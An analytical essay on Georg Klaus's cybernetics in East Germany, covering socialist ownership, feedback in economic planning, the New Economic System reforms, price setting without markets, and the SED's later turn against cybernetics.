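Klaus came close to this problem when he described learning machines. In Franz's summary, experience modifies what the designer built in and programmed. A learning machine can therefore move away from its first instructions. But in the passages that Franz quotes, Klaus does not specify which instructions a machine must never alter, or how people would notice that it had altered them. His remarks on the essence of thinking do not solve the problem, because a machine can do harm without thinking, as the apprentice's broom did when it caused a flood.

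### Who uses the machine?

Klaus thought the danger came from the people who own the machines. Kiss reports that in *Zukunftsperspektiven* Klaus predicted powerful information centres and wrote that whoever controlled them would ultimately control human life. The West German trade unionist Ludwig Rosenberg asked in 1963 whether man would remain the master of his invention or become its slave. A Marxist could object that "man" here includes both the factory owner and the people the owner dismisses. Klaus was asking which people would be in control, and he relied on socialist ownership and planning to ensure that it was the right ones.

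This is a stronger argument than the one about dialectical thinking, because the people who install computers in factories or ministries decide what they are for. But it holds only if the owners can control the machine once it is running. Baranowsky describes an American air-defence computer that checked radar reports of supposed attackers without human help, assessed the military risk, could put the nuclear forces on alert and informed the president. The president still formally decided between war and peace, but in Baranowsky's opinion the real decision had passed to a machine without a conscience.

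Baranowsky still believed that machines would remain slaves. He thought they had no self-awareness and therefore no values, so robots could seize power only if people lost their own sense of good and evil. His example counts against this view, because an air-defence computer can help to start a war by mistake without wanting anything. Public ownership would not have removed this danger. If a computer reported incoming missiles, a Soviet commander, like an American one, would have had only minutes to decide whether to believe the report.

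## How was socialist ownership supposed to keep automation serving society, and did it?

Klaus relied on public ownership to put the right people in charge of the machines. In several works between the early 1960s and 1973, he argued that private owners obstruct the full use of cybernetics, so society has to take over the factories. As their common owner, society could in his view set the goals of the whole economy. He thought the people carrying out the economic plan would notice where it went wrong, and their feedback would correct it.

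### Why ownership?

Klaus wrote in *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* (1964), in a passage Baker translates, that cybernetics develops in both capitalist and socialist countries but can reach its best development only under socialism. He blamed "major obstacles" arising from private ownership, but did not name them there. According to Segal, Klaus's student Liebscher held in the same year that the "anarchy of production" hindered the use of cybernetic principles under capitalism. The phrase is the Marxist term for an economy in which firms decide separately what to make.

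Suppose three steelmakers notice that steel is scarce, and each builds a mill big enough to fill the gap. When all three mills open, the country has far more steel than it can use. A common owner could have compared the plans beforehand and built one mill. This is a real advantage, but the owner has to estimate the gap correctly, and if it doesn't, there is no rival to profit from the mistake.

The argument also helped Klaus against critics such as Hermann Ley, who attacked Wiener in *Dämon Technik?* (Technology, a Demon?) in 1961. Ley wrote that "Wiener's fetish is information technique" and accused him of leaving science for a false utopia. In a passage Segal quotes, he added that classes and property relations are material realities, which change through production and class struggle, not through information. This is a serious objection to any cybernetics of society. If a factory owner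 and the workers disagree about wages, exchanging figures faster will not settle the dispute, because both sides may already know them.

Klaus could agree with much of this. In a 1970 article in *Einheit*, he wrote that science serves whichever class rules and plays a part in the struggle between the two social systems. He also denied that a control diagram of Marx's theory of value and price could replace the theory, since political economy had to supply the content. On this view, the conflict over wages ends when a workers' state takes over the factory, and better information then benefits everybody. But a planner who wants more output and a worker who wants a slower pace still have different interests after the takeover. Ley's objection therefore also applies to East Germany, although he hardly intended that.

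It was also unclear how society would set the goals. At an October 1962 conference whose proceedings Klaus edited, the planning expert Johannes Rudolf described the entire economy as a control loop. In Baker's summary, production was the controlled process, statistics and accounts measured it, and the state corrected it through laws, wages, prices and supplies. Rudolf cited Klaus in support, but the scheme was his own. The two goals he named were building socialism and satisfying people's material and cultural needs better and better.

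A thermostat has to be set to a number, and neither of these goals is a number. Someone has to decide how many flats the country will build and how much steel it will use for machines instead. In East Germany the party leadership, the Politburo, made those decisions, so "society" set the goals only in the sense that the Politburo set them in its name.

### Democracy as regulation

In 1966 Klaus criticised planning by command by equating total centralism with steering and complete democracy with regulation. A fully steered society can function only while nothing unexpected happens. Suppose planners in Berlin order a factory to build 1,000 tractors by October, and in June a fire destroys the plant that makes the bearings. Under pure steering, the factory keeps assembling tractors that cannot move, because no report of the fire can change the order. Under regulation, the factory reports the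 shortage, and the planners find other bearings or lower the target.

Democracy takes more than regulation, because people also need a say in the goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not the people in it want that temperature, and a well-informed dictator could correct a plan every day without letting anyone else choose its goals. Klaus tried to provide for this say in his account of democratic centralism, the Leninist principle that lower bodies elect the higher ones and then carry out their decisions. In East German practice it mostly meant obedience, but Franz shows that Klaus read it as a principle of participation.

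Klaus took his model from the Greek writer Plutarch, who compared governing a city with steering a ship. Unlike a helmsman, who answers to a captain and steers with a separate rudder, a politician has to be both helmsman and captain and steer with his own speech. A speaker can hear how the audience responds and improve the argument, or even change the aim. Klaus altered the comparison to give the crew a larger part. Working people were to influence the leadership through feedback and share in management, planning and forecasting.

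Klaus did not expect socialism to abolish hierarchy, but he wanted hierarchies to become "multistable", a term from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for a system whose parts can each recover their balance without upsetting the rest. In Klaus's version, only framework decisions bind each subsystem, and within that framework it must make its own decisions.

A ministry might, for example, tell a shoe factory to make 200,000 pairs a year from a fixed supply of leather. If children's sizes sell out in March, the factory makes more of them without asking anybody. If the leather runs short, the factory cannot solve the problem alone, and under Klaus's scheme its workers would take part in revising the target. The scheme's weak point is that Klaus's definition of a framework does not limit how much a ministry can prescribe. A ministry that also set the sizes, the colours and the number of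 shifts would still have issued a framework.

His idea was still bold. Segal notes that Klaus treated the party itself as a system that could learn, and so implicitly questioned its leading role. A party that learns from the people below it must sometimes have been wrong. Franz also finds a deep irony in the choice of Plutarch, who was advising a young relative on how to govern a Greek city under Roman officials and told him to remember that he was a subject himself. The same advice applied to East German leaders, whose reforms depended on Moscow's tolerance.

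### How often should a director look?

Klaus and Gerda Schnauß applied these ideas to a single office in their 1965 article on socialist management. According to Segal, they were mainly attacking bureaucracy, which they defined as the collection, transmission, processing and storage of information and thought adapted too slowly. The director of a group of firms first had to identify which fluctuations mattered. Shannon's limit, 1/(2*B*), where *B* is the highest frequency of those fluctuations, would then give the longest acceptable interval between checks.

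Suppose a fault in a cement works recurs every ten days, so that daily output swings smoothly between 90 and 110 tonnes. The fault's frequency is 1/10 per day, so the director has to check more often than every 1/(2 × 1/10) = 5 days. A director who checks every ten days always measures output at the same point in the cycle. If the first reading is 110 tonnes, all the others will be too, and the director won't detect the fault.

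Checking every eight days is more dangerous, because the readings then run 110, 103, 92, 92, 103 and 110, which suggests a slow decline and recovery over forty days that isn't happening. The director might order extra fuel to stop the apparent decline and then cancel the order when output seemed to recover, adding a new disturbance to the existing one. Even a check every five days can fail, since both readings in each cycle may come when output is exactly 100. A check every four days avoids both problems.

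The example is instructive, but few disturbances in a factory are so regular. A boiler that bursts once, for instance, has no frequency to measure. Another limitation is that the theorem helps the director watch the firms but not the reverse, although Klaus's account of democratic centralism required both.

### The New Economic System

East Germany had a chance to try regulation in practice when the SED began the New Economic System in 1963. The Soviet economist Evsei Liberman had started a debate across Eastern Europe in 1962 with his article "Plan, Profit, Bonus". The East German reform, designed by Erich Apel and Günter Mittag, went further than anything Moscow was proposing. Baker found that Klaus and Rudolf belonged to a working group on science and technology that advised the Central Committee.

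In Apel and Mittag's model, a firm's superiors treated it as a black box, a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden. The association in charge of a branch of industry would look at what each firm used and delivered, influence it through incentives, and leave the director to organise production. This came close to Klaus's idea of subsystems with their own freedom of decision. In 1964 Ulbricht even named "a certain self-regulation" as the aim, though on the basis of the plan.

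Some reformers hoped to get rid of much of the bureaucracy. In 1967 *Der Spiegel* reported that one group of young technocrats called its computer "the functionary guillotine". Cybernetics had less effect in most factories. The political scientist Jeffrey Kopstein, whom Baker cites, found that middle and lower managers generally ridiculed it because few could see what it had to do with production. Thiel admits that he and Klaus wanted to influence state planning but were far too weak to do so, even with Ulbricht's support.

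Baker reproduces a 1966 control diagram from an article by the East German author W. Löser. In it, the State Planning Commission issues targets, and economic facts flow back to the ministries. All the disturbances come from outside the system, so the diagram has no place for a disturbance that the planners cause themselves, such as a foolish target.

### Prices without a market

The largest change was to industrial prices. Segal explains that officials now calculated them from production costs and a planned rate of profit. This was more rational than keeping old prices that did not cover costs, but prices still did not respond to shortages.

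Suppose a pump costs 800 marks to make, and officials allow a profit of 10 per cent, so the price is 880 marks. Factories want a hundred pumps, but the maker can supply only sixty. The price stays at 880, so the maker has no reason to expand and the buyers have no reason to manage with fewer. If waste then raises the maker's cost to 900 marks per pump, the price rises to 990 marks at the next revision. The maker's profit on each pump goes up from 80 to 90 marks, so this feedback rewards waste when it should correct it.

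Segal reproduces a diagram Klaus drew in 1960 of a better feedback loop, taken from Marx's account of prices under capitalism. When the price of a product is above its value, capital flows into the industry, output rises and the price falls. When the price is below the value, capital leaves and the price recovers. Klaus used the diagram to justify calling Marx the first cybernetician, a deliberately extreme phrase. The loop is an excellent example of negative feedback, but it operates under capitalism, which is awkward for Klaus because he held that private ownership stood in the way of cybernetics.

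Franz bases his main objection on this difficulty. Klaus could describe the control loops of capitalism quite well, but found it much harder to describe those of East German socialism, because economic control loops do not exist without a functioning market. Under the reform, managers were supposed to act as if there were a market, while officials still set prices by administrative and political criteria. The Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich von Hayek had similarly argued that planners cannot value goods properly without market prices, which combine knowledge scattered among countless people, including some that those people could not put into words.

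Franz's claim is too strong. A warehouse can order more screws whenever a bin is half empty, and this works whether or not anybody pays for the screws. Feedback about quantities can therefore keep a factory supplied, but it is much less help in deciding whether scarce steel should go into pumps or trams. Both may be in short supply, and the planner then needs some common measure of what each is worth. The objection does hold for the economy as a whole, which Klaus wanted to regulate.

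According to Franz, Klaus explained the failure differently, blaming the leadership rather than the mechanisms of regulation. In his view, the leadership had applied these mechanisms improperly and half-heartedly, repeatedly withdrawn them, buried them under authoritarian structures and returned to direct steering from above. Klaus was judging the reform itself, decades before Franz raised his objection.

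The record supports much of it. In 1968 the leadership added new central controls for a few favoured industries, including chemicals, machine building and electronics. Ulbricht and Mittag wanted to make East Germany a world leader in these fields, under the slogan "overtaking without catching up". The money went to these industries, and the rest of the economy stagnated.

But Klaus's explanation leaves open why the leaders kept interfering. They did so because nobody could stop them. A state that owns every factory can quickly take back a director's freedom, and is most likely to do so when the director uses it in ways the state dislikes. The economic historian André Steiner, whom Franz quotes, thought that with state ownership so dominant, only highly competent democratic bodies could have chosen the favoured industries properly. East Germany had no such bodies. If Steiner was right, the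 half-hearted application resulted from how the state exercised its ownership, and Klaus could not treat it as bad luck.

### Large computers and small ones

The same public owner could also buy very different machines. In 1959 N. Joachim Lehmann, a professor of applied mathematics in Dresden, built the D4a, a small programmable computer for one person's desk. He wanted such machines to complement the large ones. Franz quotes Lehmann's later recollection of the official view that the country needed powerful computing centres because only these would make it possible to steer the whole society centrally. The small computer was an obstacle to this because it would have spread computing power to people the centre could hardly supervise.

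Lehmann was defending his own invention, but his technical point is sound. A firm with its own computer can check whether the planners' targets are consistent with its supplies, while a firm that sends its figures to a distant centre gets back only the results the centre chooses to send. Klaus's self-regulating subsystems needed machines like Lehmann's more than a bigger computing centre, though in 1962 they had little of either. The economist Herbert Luck told the October conference that planners in Rostock, an important industrial city, had access to a single computer.

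### The party turns against cybernetics

Some party leaders were uneasy well before the reform ended. In 1966 the Politburo asked Liebscher to study how the party might reorganise its own information system. According to Segal, three senior figures, Kurt Hager, Erich Honecker and Mittag, reprimanded him for his text. In public, the party still supported cybernetics. Ulbricht told the congress of April 1967 that the party would study the subject until it had mastered it completely, and Neuer Weg (1968), a journal of the Central Committee, recommended cybernetics as a strictly logical tool for planning and management.

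*Cybernetics — Marxism — Jurisprudence* (Csizmas, 1971) quotes the nuclear physicist Heinz Barwich, who said in 1965 that East Germany had to adopt cybernetics to keep pace with the West. But computers need information, which the Soviet authorities feared. He believed that by making cybernetics possible, the Communist state was forging the weapon that would destroy its ruling class, just as capitalism had created the proletariat.

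In August 1968 Soviet-led troops ended the reforms in Czechoslovakia, where cybernetics had also inspired some of the reformers. The East German campaign followed in April 1969. Speakers at a Central Committee meeting criticised an article Liebscher had published in the magazine *Spektrum*, and on 30 April Hager, the party's chief ideologist, attacked him by name in *Neues Deutschland*. *Spektrum*'s editor-in-chief immediately lost his post. Segal thinks the Committee panicked mainly because cybernetics might call the party's leading role into question.

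The SED abandoned what remained of the economic reform in December 1970, and Honecker replaced Ulbricht in May 1971. Segal writes that Honecker then told the party congress that cybernetics and systems research were pseudosciences. This wording rests on Segal's report alone. He cites an article published that November in *Einheit* by Hager, who was more careful. Hager accepted cybernetics as one science among others but refused to let it replace Marxism-Leninism. If the language of cybernetics became the party's language, he wrote, the party would cease to be Marxist-Leninist. He also complained that describing socialism as a cybernetic system undermined its class content. Ley had made a similar objection to Wiener ten years earlier, so Klaus's appeal to ownership had not settled the matter.

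Segal reads Klaus's preface to the 1973 edition of *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* as almost a self-criticism. In the same edition, however, Klaus still demanded the participation that democratic centralism promised. The party did not want this, but it still wanted the machines. Vahrenkamp (2019) concludes that only the computer applications survived from the broad promise of cybernetics.

### Feedback that the planners did not control

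East German planners could make their results look better without improving them, because their party, the SED, controlled the newspapers, the trade unions and the lists of candidates for parliament. People had few ways of reporting the planners' mistakes that did not go through the party.

Common ownership does not solve this problem. East German citizens owned the factories in common, but they had little control over them because they could neither see the accounts nor dismiss the managers. A state could own the factories and still permit independent unions and contested elections, so public ownership as such is not at fault. But Klaus's argument depended on these institutions, and he could not openly demand them in a one-party state. Not all the reformers wanted them, either. In *The Prussian Heresy*, a 1970 CIA study that warns that its thesis is speculative, Ogle described the reformers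 as accepting central control by a larger elite that would include technocrats. In the wording that Baker quotes, "popular economic desires (feedback)" would serve as a check. Such feedback lets consumers influence the supply of goods such as shoes, but it does not give citizens the power to vote out a minister.

Workers did once correct the planners, through an unauthorised strike. In June 1953, about 300 building workers in East Berlin stopped work over higher work quotas. By the next day the strike had grown into a protest of some 40,000 people, who called on the government to resign. Soviet troops put it down with tanks. Yet Baker finds that the rising effectively ruled out changes to the quotas in later years, even when the economy was short of labour. The rising was a crude and damaging form of feedback, but it worked because the leadership could not alter it.

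People could also leave. Thousands went to the West, many of them skilled workers and engineers whom the planners needed. Their departures showed what they thought of conditions in East Germany, and officials could not make this information look better before it reached Berlin. The government stopped the departures in August 1961 by building the Wall, and less than two years later it began a reform intended to bring feedback into the economy.
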